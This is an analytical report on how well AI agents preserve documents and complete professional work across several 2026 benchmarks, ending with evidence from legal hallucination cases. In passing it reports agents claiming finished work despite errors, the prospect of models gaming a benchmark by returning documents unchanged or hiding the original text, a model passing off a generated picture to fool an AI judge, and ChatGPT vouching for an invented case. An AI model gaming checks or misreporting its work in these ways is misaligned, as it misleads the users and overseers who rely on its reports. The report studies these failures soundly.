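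## Objections to the document test, and what better tools change

In the main experiment, the models had no tools and had to write out every document in full. Programmers who use coding agents every day would find this an odd way to edit a file. Laban and colleagues anticipated this criticism and repeated the test with tools for four of the OpenAI models, all of which scored lower than they had without tools.

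### The experiment with tools

The harness gave each model tools to read, write and delete files, run Python programs on them, and declare the job finished. The write tool could only create a new file or replace the entire contents of an existing one. Each model saw only the file names at first, so it could leave the distracting files unopened. GPT 5.4 opened only 16% of them, which should have helped, because distracting text had lowered its score in the main experiment.

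| Model | Score without tools | Score with tools | Change in points | Edits made by running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5% | 68.3% | −3.2 | 45% |
| GPT 5.2 | 66.1% | 63.4% | −2.7 | 39% |
| GPT 5.1 | 60.5% | 52.1% | −8.4 | 15% |
| GPT 4.1 | 49.5% | 40.4% | −9.1 | 10% |

The average drop was about 6 points. GPT 5.4 ran code for 45% of its edits, wrote the files out itself for 49%, and did both for 6%. The two models that ran code most often lost about 3 points, and the two that seldom did lost 8 or 9. This is weak evidence that running code protects a document, because there were only four models and the ones that used more code were also better in general.

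The researchers suggest that tools hurt partly because they give the model more to read. The models used tools 8 to 12 times per task and took in two to five times as much text as without them, and models tend to do worse with long prompts. But that count adds up the text of every call to the model, including whatever the harness resends. If each of GPT 5.4's roughly eight tool uses took a separate call, its average prompt was about a quarter as long as the single prompt in the main experiment.

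Their other explanation is more convincing. They had left out edits that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet, because few people would need a language model for them. The remaining edits require some understanding of the text, such as deciding whether a conference dinner counts as travel, which no simple program can do. Laban told VentureBeat that models cannot yet write reliable programs on the spot for so many kinds of file. When they get stuck, "they resort to reading and rewriting entire files", which brings back the original risk.

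After the first round trip, GPT 5.4, the best model in this experiment, scored 5.1 points lower with tools than without them. It did not decline any faster with tools after that, keeping about three-quarters of its remaining score over the next nine round trips in both cases. For GPT 4.1, the gap doubled from 4.5 points to 9.1.

### Commands that change only part of a file

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected on Hacker News that reading and writing whole files was "just round-tripping with an extra step". Modern coding agents have commands that replace or insert one piece of text and leave the rest of the file alone. Willison accepted that the better models might have made such edits through Python, but expected an experienced engineer to get better scores by improving the harness.

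To change 1,840 to 1,480 with a replace command, a model outputs the old line and the new one, and the harness swaps them. The model never writes the other lines, so it cannot miscopy them. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that Claude Code's command returns an error unless the old text matches exactly and occurs only once in the file. This stops the agent from changing the wrong one of two identical payments. Google's Gemini CLI tries looser matches when the exact one fails, and can ask a model to repair the request.

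Laban and colleagues concede that their harness was basic and "not an optimized state-of-the-art agent system". Their result shows only that the four models they tested did worse with this harness's five tools, so the abstract's claim that tool use does not improve performance on the test is too broad.

It is less clear how much Willison's commands would have raised the scores. A replace command protects text that stays where it is, but splitting a ledger moves every payment. To insert a payment into the travel file, the model still has to write out the date, recipient and amount. One commenter on Hacker News complained that Claude Code loses programmers' comments when it moves part of a function to another file, and wanted a cut-and-paste tool for agents. Another, who develops coding agents, doubted that replacing text was any more accurate than rewriting the file, and others thought its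 main benefits were speed and cost. These are personal impressions, but the problem with moving text is a real limit. Replace and insert commands should help most with small corrections, and DELEGATE-52 was designed to favour larger changes.

In the interview with VentureBeat, Laban advised developers to build narrow tools for each kind of file, such as a function that moves entries within a ledger. The treasurer's model would then only choose the category, and ordinary software would copy the entry.

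Some newer prototypes also limit the damage an agent can do. *PatchWrite* (2026) allows only small edits to a scientific manuscript and undoes any that stop it from compiling. In a stress test with deliberately introduced faults, it scored 1.00 for preserving existing work, while the coarser alternative scored 0.00. Because the test supplied the correct repairs, it shows that the mechanism protects the text but doesn't show whether a model would choose the right edit.

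*RevGuard* (2026) sets out in advance which parts of a document an agent may change, and fixed checks enforce these limits before the software saves anything. It also deals with the danger of an agent overwriting someone else's edits, which DELEGATE-52 does not cover. If a colleague corrects the ledger while the agent is working on an older copy, the agent will erase the correction if it writes back the whole file. The paper acknowledges that such a system can block every unsafe change and still fail to make the edit the user wanted.

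### Whether reversing edits is a fair test

Merging several files into one ledger is an ordinary request, even though few people split a ledger into categories and then ask for it to be put back together. The models were not told which instructions were reversals, so the test was effectively a series of 20 separate jobs. A treasurer who requested 20 edits of similar difficulty, none of which reversed another, might lose about as much, but she would have no original to compare the result with.

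Her edits would probably be easier, though. The researchers required each edit to transform existing content, while much real work on a ledger is adding a payment or correcting a name. DELEGATE-52 is therefore a better guide to reorganising the books over a year than to routine bookkeeping.

A round trip also can't show whether the edit or its reversal caused the damage. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% in its first round trip. If both steps were equally damaging, each lost about 2.9%, but nearly all the loss could have come from the reversals, which many users would never request. A high score doesn't prove that the first edit was good either, since a poor edit may be easy to undo.

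Laban and colleagues set out the assumptions behind the method in an appendix. Some of them, such as the requirement that the edits work in any order, the researchers could ensure through the design of the test. Two others depend on how the models behave:

- The model must really attempt the edit.
- An error in the first half must survive the second half, and the second half must not happen to cancel it.

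The assumption about errors fails for the misfiled hotel bill, which merging by date puts back in its place.

GPT 5.4 checked individual steps and found full or partial attempts in about 94% of them, which supports the assumption that models really try to follow the instructions. Even where the round trip scored below 20%, it found such attempts in 82.3% of steps, so low scores mostly reflect failed attempts. In another 8% of these low-scoring steps, earlier damage had made the instruction impossible to follow, for example because the relevant entries no longer existed.

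The same check found that models had attempted only part of the instruction in 16.7% of steps. A partial edit is usually easier to reverse, so the researchers warn that their scores may be slightly too high. The exact rate is uncertain because the sample deliberately included steps from every range of scores and the judge was one of the tested models. Among round trips that scored 98% or more, 9.5% of steps were still only partial attempts, so a document can be restored intact even when the model did only part of the requested edit.

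Most of these flaws raise scores, so they cast some doubt on the 11 fields in which Gemini 3.1 Pro counted as ready. They give little reason to think it was ready in the other 41.

### The missing human baseline

Bookkeepers make mistakes too. The researchers tested no people, so the treasurer cannot tell from GPT 5.4's 71.5% whether a colleague would do better with the ledger.

Commenters on Hacker News disagreed about how well people would do on the test. One argued that someone who read a document and then had to reproduce all of it with the edits would lose more than 25%. That may be true, but people with a computer would copy and paste the unchanged text. Another expected people to do much better than models on long jobs. A third, who had worked in the US Navy's bureaucracy, recalled that mistakes corrected in one round of review came back in the next because staff pasted in old text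 from their own copies. People can evidently corrupt documents too, though perhaps in different ways.

Because a bookkeeper would remember the original ledger, a fair version of the test for people could pass the document along a chain. One bookkeeper would split the ledger, another who had never seen it would merge the files, and so on for 20 edits. Everyone would use their normal software and follow the same instructions as the models, and the same program would score the result. Researchers would also need to record how long each edit took, whether losses came in large pieces, and how often people reported problems, since a colleague who warns that two payments may be missing is much safer to rely on than one who loses them without saying so.

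Such a study would be expensive but possible. One document from each of the 52 fields would require 1,040 edits, or 520 hours of specialist work at half an hour per edit.

A human baseline would affect how to read the 98% threshold. The threshold would be a reasonable standard if professionals averaged 99%, but if they averaged 90%, models would be failing some fields in which they did as well as the people who now do the work. In either case the models would have lost the same amount of content, so the baseline matters for choosing between a model and a colleague, and much less for deciding whether a model's output needs checking.

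### Models released since the test

All 19 models date from March 2026 or earlier. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5 and the GPT-6 series, Anthropic has released Claude Opus 4.7 and several successors, and Google has released Gemini 4. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published DELEGATE-52 results for any of them, or for a production harness such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The test is publicly available, so other researchers could run it on these systems.

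Scores rose strongly from GPT 4o to GPT 5.4, but that trend is no substitute for the missing results on newer models. The loss per round trip halved about every seven months when measured from GPT 4o, but only about every ten or eleven months when measured from GPT 4.1, which came out five months later. Newer models very probably do better than GPT 5.4, but the trend is too irregular to show whether they reach 98%, or in how many fields.

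A high score from a future model would also need some scrutiny. Laban and colleagues suggest that developers could use the 52 fields to train models. They warn that a model trained this way might learn to return documents unchanged or to keep a hidden copy of the original text. Anyone reporting a new result should therefore repeat the check on whether the model attempted the edits.

*Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), published by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, reports related tests of newer models. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents saw only screenshots and worked with clicks and keystrokes. With code tools instead of the browser, the top models scored 2 to 3 points higher, at a half to a third of the cost. Tools helped here, but the comparison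 was with working from screenshots, which is different from writing out a file. Most of the lost points came from misread values, and the agents usually reported the work as done anyway.

The resemblance to the DELEGATE-52 threshold is a coincidence. The 52 tasks were separate, so the 98% measures how well agents do a single job but not what happens to a file after 20 of them.

*AVCodeEdit* (2026) tested repeated edits by coding agents working on audio and video. GPT-6.1 Sol and two smaller Chinese models received one new editing goal in each of three rounds, within the same session and project. At the end, more than 92% of the checks on earlier edits still passed. Of the checks on preserving the source material that passed at first, only 88 to 92% still passed by the third round. The agents had tools and a record of their own work, and one used a much newer model, but they still damaged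 material they should have left alone. Video is harder to preserve than a ledger, so these figures are weak evidence about text, but they are a reason not to assume that newer agents have solved the problem.

*WordInferBench* (2026) comes closest to a production version of the document test. It runs Claude Code, Codex and Kimi CLI on Word files and gives separate scores for making the requested change and for preserving the other content. Each run starts afresh, so it does not measure how damage builds up.

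### Harnesses that check the work as it proceeds

In a clarifying note of May 2026, Microsoft describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and diagnostic tool, and cautions against treating its simplified harness as representative of production systems built for particular jobs. It also says the findings do not show that today's AI systems lack practical value. These limits on the claim are fair, but Microsoft sells such systems, and its note contains no measurements of how well they preserve documents. The company still calls reliable delegation of long tasks an open problem.

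Other tests confirm that the choice of harness can greatly affect a model's score. On WeaveBench, a set of 114 computer tasks that combine work on screen with typed commands, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 41.2% of the tasks in Claude Code but only 13.2% in Codex CLI. GPT-5.5 completed 35.1% in Codex CLI and 14.9% in Claude Code. Each model did more than twice as well in its own developer's harness, so a test that uses a single harness can underestimate a model's ability.

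These figures appear in Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, who built a harness of their own at the Chinese company Alibaba. They argue that an agent on a long job loses track of what it has done, and that if it wrongly believes a step is complete, it will build later steps on that belief. Their design divides the work among three roles, usually played by the same model:

1. A manager keeps a list of requirements, files and established facts. It chooses the next piece of work and writes a short contract stating the goal, the limits and the conditions for success. It cannot touch the files.
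2. An executor starts with a fresh prompt, does that piece of work and reports back. The harness then discards the rest of the executor's history.
3. An auditor, also with a fresh prompt, inspects the actual files or screen without being allowed to change them. The manager marks a requirement as complete only if the audit supports it.

With the ledger, the manager might ask for the travel file first and require that every travel payment appear in it once, with its amount unchanged. If the executor left out a ferry ticket but reported success, the auditor could find the omission before the work continued.

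The researchers compared this design with Claude Code alone, using the same model. They tested both on WeaveBench, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (difficult command-line tasks) and OSWorld 2.0 (long jobs in desktop software).

| Test | Model | Claude Code alone | With LongHorizon-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% |
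| OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.0% | 34.3% |

The large improvement on WeaveBench comes from the harness, since the model did not change. However, the 80.7% can't be fairly compared with Opus 4.7's 41.2%, because Ma and colleagues gave their agents full administrator rights on the test computer, while the official runs used an ordinary account. On OSWorld 2.0, the score tripled, but only to about 9 of 108 tasks.

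All three tests measure whether an agent finishes a job, while DELEGATE-52 measures whether the rest of the document stays intact. The auditor looks for damaged or deleted files, which should catch some of the large losses behind most low scores. A single changed amount is harder to catch, because the auditor would have to compare each new entry with the old ledger. It is more likely to do so if the manager has made unchanged amounts a condition of success.

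## Completing whole projects to a professional standard

A model could edit the treasurer's ledger 20 times without losing a payment and still produce accounts that her board can't use, perhaps because they lack a comparison with last year. This kind of failure is harder to test for than lost content. DELEGATE-52 used the original document as its answer key, but two good bookkeepers would write different reports from the same ledger, and both could be right. Researchers therefore need people to judge the result, or tasks with a definite answer that a program can check.

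Tests of finished work can also miss the damage that DELEGATE-52 measures. In Agents' Last Exam, a large test of professional tasks, the agent can read the input files but can write only to a separate output folder, so it cannot corrupt the originals. A good score is evidence that an agent can do the job, but not that it would leave the ledger intact while working on the only copy.

### Freelance projects judged against a professional's work

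The Remote Labor Index is the test most like a real commission. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, built it with Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI developers. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) bought samples of past work, mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, and kept 240 projects. Each includes the client's brief, the freelancer's starting files and the delivered work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages were higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

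One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement to go with a recorded voiceover. The researchers left out projects that required talking to the client or working in a team, and those that judges could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as the hidden parts of a website. The remaining projects are mostly design, video, audio and architecture, with some data analysis and writing.

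The agent receives the brief and the files and works alone. A human judge then compares its work with the freelancer's and chooses one of three verdicts:

1. It does not satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's work, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It does that and is better overall.

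The second and third verdicts count as passes. Three judges assess each project, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

The researchers report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds because almost everything failed in the first round of tests. If two judges had each passed 3% of the projects at random, they would still have agreed about 94% of the time. The researchers also rechecked every piece of work the judges had passed, which is a better safeguard.

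In October 2025 the best of six agents, a commercial product called Manus, met the standard on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). These were cheaper projects, together worth 1.2% of the set's total value. Most of the failures were easy to see. Judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' work, missing parts in 35.7%, and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. Some work had several of these faults. Failures included an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

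By July 2026, automation rates had risen considerably. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Many reports give 16.1% for Fable 5, the first published figure. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete. Even if Fable 5 had failed all the missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%.

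The rate changed so quickly that even a statement from someone who worked on the test was soon out of date. In mid-June, Dunham (2026) told human resources managers in *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* that the rate had barely moved since the launch. The article, which presents the index as a new Scale AI benchmark, quotes Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a Scale AI researcher who worked on it: "After six months we are still seeing less than 5%". That was correct at the time, when the leader, Claude Opus 4.6, had 4.2%, but it was no longer true about three weeks later. The July figures are now several months old, and stronger models have come out since.

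Some of the improvement came from better working conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the first agents had a one-hour limit and little of the software they needed. By July each agent had up to 24 hours and a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent played a demanding client and sent the work back for revision. Opus 4.5 had already been given a much longer limit and better software than the first agents and still scored only about 4%, so more time and software were not enough by themselves. But nobody has run the 2025 models under the July conditions, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the models.

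Opus 4.8 passed on 20 projects and GPT-5.5 on 15, a gap small enough that a slightly different set of projects could have reversed the order. Fable 5 passed on about 38, which is probably too large a lead to be luck. However, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, while the other two had $50. The organisers gave it more because its tokens cost more.

A 15.8% success rate is far too low for a client who wants to delegate a project without checking the result. If every attempt used the full $150 budget, each acceptable project would cost about $950, compared with the $633 that a freelancer charged on average. Actual spending was lower, because the organisers set the cap high enough for most attempts to finish below it. However, the client would also have to work out which one in six projects to accept. Judges in the original study took about 11 minutes per project, and they had a professional's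 version to compare it with, which a real client does not.

The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates stayed level or rose slightly as projects took people longer, so the client couldn't improve the odds by handing over only short jobs. The agents couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a professional, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. In the software tasks behind Ord's constant-risk model, by contrast, agents did worse on longer tasks.

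### Tasks that a program can grade

Human judges are slow and expensive, but an AI judge proved a poor substitute. The Center for AI Safety built one that opened and inspected the files as a client might, and tuned it until its pass rate for older models matched the human one. But it passed far too many projects from newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture should have shown the project's 3D model, which was crude and misshapen, but a judge would have to open the 3D model to find this out.

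Agents' Last Exam deals with the problem by using tasks that ordinary software can grade. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), led from the University of California, Berkeley, assembled 1,490 tasks in 55 fields with more than 250 professionals, who supplied projects they had already completed. About a fifth of the tasks had not yet had a final quality check.

Rebuilding an existing role-playing game in different software qualifies as a task because a program can check whether the maps, characters and events match. Designing a new game would not qualify, since the program would have nothing to compare the result with. A small minority of tasks, such as those that produce video clips, need a language model to answer narrow yes-or-no questions about the result. Many tasks have a condition that the work must meet to earn any credit. For example, a cutting path for a machine tool scores zero if the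 tool would hit something it shouldn't, however precise the rest of the path is. An agent passes a task only if it earns full credit.

This makes the grading more consistent but limits what the test can cover. The test could include the treasurer's report if the task were to reproduce the category totals, but it would be hard to include the decision about which figures her board needs to see.

When the researchers tested agents on the public part of the collection, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness did best and passed 24.0% of the tasks. They had divided these tasks into three overlapping tiers:

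| Tier | Tasks | Passed by GPT-5.5 in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (partly within reach of current agents) | 67 | 38.1% |
| Full-Spectrum (at least one task from each field) | 55 | 22.7% |
| Last-Exam (the hardest) | 38 | 0.0% |

The paper's abstract gives an average pass rate of 2.6% for the hardest tier, and news reports have repeated it, but the figure no longer matches the paper's main results. No agent there passed more than one of the 38 tasks, which is 2.6%, and most passed none, so the average must be lower. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the transcript of a talk by two of the researchers, gives an average below 1%.

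Later models have done much better. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, an archived leaderboard from a company that helped fund the test, ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first, with 38.2% on 147 public tasks. On the hardest tier, it passed six of 38 tasks (15.8%). The organisers replace some of the public tasks about every six months so that developers can't train models on them, and the current version has 122. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 45.9%, and a more recent summary of the same leaderboard ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, with 47.5%, or 58 tasks.

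The 2.6% and 47.5% scores are not directly comparable, because the first is an average over many agents on the hardest tasks and the second is the best agent's score on a mixture of tasks. The newer task set also seems to be 5 to 8 points easier for some models. With the same harnesses, Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% on the older set and 43.4% on the newer one, and GPT-6 Astra scored 34.2% and 42.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 30% on both. The archived leaderboard alone is a fairer measure of progress, where GPT-5.5 scored 26.6% and Opus 5.5 scored 38.2%.

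Scores differ more between fields than between good models. Sun and colleagues compared the average scores of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 in each field, counting partial credit. Both models scored highest in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, at roughly 55 to 85%. Business and law came next, at 50 to 55%, and education was lowest, at less than 25%. In manufacturing, the speakers at Snorkel AI's event described a chain of tasks in which an agent turns a blueprint into a 3D model, simulates how the plastic will flow in a mould and plans the cutting. No agent had scored more than 10% on those tasks or passed any of them.

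The two models come from different companies but had much the same strong and weak fields, so the pattern probably isn't specific to one model's training. Sun and colleagues suggest it arises because developers train agents mostly on work that resembles programming. The exact ranking of fields is less reliable, because many have very few tasks. The current public set has 19 in business and finance but only two in law and two in education and information.

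Sun and colleagues found that about three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failed tasks came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, and fewer from carrying out a sound plan badly. Agents that didn't know how specialists do a job tended to improvise a script instead of using the specialists' software. Better tools alone are therefore unlikely to solve the problem. The researchers also found that the choice of model affected scores about three times as much as the choice of harness, provided the harness was good.

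### Why GDPval gives a much better impression

Models have scored far higher on GDPval, a test from OpenAI, than on either of these tests. GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, in the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a quote for a customer. In another, the supervisor of a private investigation firm must combine two field reports into one report on an insurance claim. Experts devised the tasks, which take a professional seven hours on average. Other experts compare the model's work with a professional's, without being told which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie.

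Brand and Burnham report that the highest result in February 2026 was 74%, from GPT-5.2 Pro, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Many models have come out since, so this is best treated as a minimum for what current ones can do.

The standard version of GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of GDPval comparisons at its highest effort setting. At medium effort, it scored 2.5% on the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Higher effort might have raised its RLI score, but hardly by a factor of 28, so most of the gap must come from differences between the tests.

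The type of file is probably the main reason. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, delivered as text or as Word, Excel and similar files. Remote Labor Index projects mostly call for visual or audio work, and models are generally weaker with images, sound and video than with text. The harness added to the problem in the early tests. As Brand and Burnham point out, one version ran on Linux, where Photoshop and some other standard programs don't work. Another steered agents towards a separate video generator, so an agent's video could fail because the generator garbled the lettering.

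Task length can't explain much of the difference by itself, even though 29 hours is about four times as long as seven, because success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall with length. The two tests also don't differ in the amount of context they provide, since both supply what the agent needs in the instructions and attached files.

The two benchmarks have different pass marks. On GDPval, the model passes if an expert prefers its work to a professional's or rates the two equal, so a mediocre answer can win if the professional's work was poor. On the Remote Labor Index, the work must also be acceptable to a reasonable client, and it is usually compared with work that a client once paid for. However, 100% is not the natural target on either scale. If two equally good professionals competed on GDPval and tied 14% of the time, each would win or tie only 57% of the comparisons, so 74% is a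 very strong result.

The treasurer still can't tell from the score how serious the model's faults were. In the 26% of cases where the experts preferred the human's work, the model's version might have been slightly less polished, or it might have had the wrong price in the quote. A manager choosing between a model and an average professional could reasonably care most about which one usually does better, but someone who plans to forward the work unread needs to know how bad the model's work is when it does worse.

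APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, shows that agents can also score low on text-based office work. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and take an expert about two hours each. Most require a short written answer. In one, the agent has to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, using a folder that also contains articles on privacy laws elsewhere and another client's papers. A language model checks the answer against a list of facts it should contain. The best score in February 2026 was 30%, from Claude Opus 4.6.

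The tasks are shorter than GDPval's, so the clutter in the folders may be part of the difficulty. Irrelevant files also lowered scores in DELEGATE-52. The agents had no web access and had to manage 79 separate tools, which Brand and Burnham suspect held them back. More importantly, the task writers used language models to help make the tasks harder. A score of 30% on such tasks is weak evidence of how often a model would succeed with an ordinary request from a lawyer or banker.

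### Whether high scores would mean that AI can do the job

Brand and Burnham argue that even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index, GDPval or APEX-Agents would not show that AI could replace the people who do this work, because the tests leave out skills that most jobs require. In each task, the agent gets complete instructions at the start, works alone and delivers its result without hearing from the client. In most jobs, people spend part of their time finding out what is wanted, and they revise the work when somebody objects to a draft. They also rely on unwritten knowledge, such as which rules their company takes seriously.

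A test version of the treasurer's job would supply the ledger, a list of categories and the report format. In the real job, a board member may mention after a meeting that a donor wants travel costs shown separately. The treasurer remembers this in December, though nothing in the ledger shows it.

If Brand and Burnham are right, models that score higher will change jobs more than they eliminate them. People would do fewer tasks themselves and spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do. The tests would then be useful for judging which pieces of work someone can delegate, but poor for estimating how many people an organisation needs.

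Others draw bolder conclusions from the same scores. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, takes the rise on the Remote Labor Index as a sign that AI is acquiring economically useful skills faster than people can find new things they do better than AI. Mazeika and colleagues argue more carefully that a system that could do all current remote work, without having trained for the test, would probably have general abilities that it could also use in new jobs. They accept, though, that a system that scored 100% might still do worse than people at the kinds of work they left out of the index.

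The disagreement is largely about whether the missing parts of a job are hard for AI or simply untested, and these scores can't settle that. Epoch AI has since tried a more direct approach. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather the context themselves, and the researchers judged the work by the standard they expect of a colleague. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the available marks.

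This result is better than Brand and Burnham's argument might suggest, since these tasks are much less tidy than those in the older tests. It weakens the idea that models can only do work that somebody has fully prepared for them. But earning 65% of the marks doesn't mean finishing 65% of the jobs, and the result comes from one small research organisation that is skilled at using AI.

### Whether low scores hide work that is nearly finished

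All-or-nothing pass rates have the opposite weakness, because a report with one wrong figure scores the same as a blank page. If the treasurer could correct the figure in two minutes, the model would still have saved her most of the work.

Agents' Last Exam gives some idea of how common this is, because it reports average scores as well as pass rates. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of the tasks and averaged 77.4% across all of them. If each pass counts as 100%, the failed tasks averaged about 58%. So failed tasks were typically more than half right, but seldom close to perfect.

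By the same calculation, Opus 5.5's failed tasks averaged about 65% on the easier Near-Term tier of the archived set and about 21% on the hardest tier, where most can't have been nearly finished. A user may well get a useful draft when an agent can almost do the work, but is more likely to have to start again when the work is well beyond its abilities.

Partial credit is also an imperfect guide to how much work a fix will take. If a condition such as "the file must open" fails, the task scores zero, even if the fix is trivial. A financial model could earn 90% of the marks and still contain a wrong assumption that affects every sheet. Sehwag gives the example of a window design that looks beautiful but has the wrong dimensions. Correcting them might take a minute if the customer notices the error before the glass is cut.

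Nearly finished work is therefore most valuable to someone who is going to check it anyway. Sehwag recommends having a person review what an agent produces, and estimates that a 30-minute task might take 10 minutes this way. Those savings disappear if finding the fault takes as long as doing the work. A user who forwards the result unread doesn't get them either, and the strict pass rate is more relevant to her.

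The table lists the main results. Scores cannot be compared across tests, or across sets of tasks within Agents' Last Exam.

| Test | Field | Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly design and media | Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% passed |
| Remote Labor Index | Same | GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% passed |
| Remote Labor Index | Same | Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% passed |
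| Remote Labor Index | Same | Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% passed |
| Agents' Last Exam, results in the paper | 55 professional fields | GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 24.0% passed |
| Agents' Last Exam, 147 tasks | Same | Claude Opus 5.5 | Late 2026 | 38.2% passed |
| Agents' Last Exam, 122 tasks | Same | GPT-6.2 Astra | Late 2026 | 47.5% passed |
| GDPval | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | GPT-5.2 Pro | February 2026 | 74% won or tied |
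| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30% |
| Epoch AI's own work | Research and design | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 65% of marks |

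## Evidence from law, accounting, medicine and customer service

Agents' Last Exam has too few law tasks to guide a law firm. Some professions have larger tests of their own, and some also have records of what happened when people relied on a model's work. These records are uneven because courts publish decisions about lawyers' mistakes, while companies mostly publish figures about their own successes.

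### Law

Lawyers use models to search for earlier cases, summarise documents, and draft or revise briefs, which are written arguments to a court. A brief relies on citations, each of which identifies an earlier decision and describes what the court decided. A model can hallucinate, or invent, the decision, the description or both.

Specialised research tools try to prevent hallucinations by searching a database of real cases and giving the model the results. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that such tools still hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33%. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it. The tests date from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to products built on current models. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI found that both specialised legal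 tools and ChatGPT answered research questions more accurately than the lawyers it had recruited for comparison. Agents have done worse on longer assignments, such as those in APEX-Agents.

In the best-known sanctions case, from 2023, Roberto Mata was suing the airline Avianca in New York over a knee injury from a serving cart, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers asked ChatGPT for precedents and put them into a brief, which a colleague signed without checking the cases. Neither Avianca's lawyers nor the judge could find several of them, so the judge ordered copies. The first lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had said yes. The lawyers then filed the text of the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge they had falsely named as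 the author of an opinion. He also dismissed Mata's claim as too late.

The lawyer checked the case by asking the program that had invented it. Anyone with access to a legal database could have found the problem in a few minutes.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, involving a kind of error that such a search would miss. The defendants told the court in January that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he or a colleague had used an AI tool to revise the brief without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. The new version dropped the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. When a cited case is real, a reader has to compare the decision with the brief to find the error.

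Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). About six weeks earlier it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). With some exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so the database omits errors that nobody noticed.

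The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had recorded 117 for the fourth quarter by 23 November. That count will rise because the quarter had more than five weeks left and because some cases are added late. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, and at least 33 of them must belong to earlier quarters, since only 117 belong to the fourth. The counts for recent quarters are therefore probably too low.

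Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline, and told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". He may well be right, since lawyers file an enormous number of documents, but nobody knows how many of them involved AI, so an error rate can't be calculated from the count. Part of the decline could also come from a shift towards misdescribing real cases, which courts are less likely to notice.

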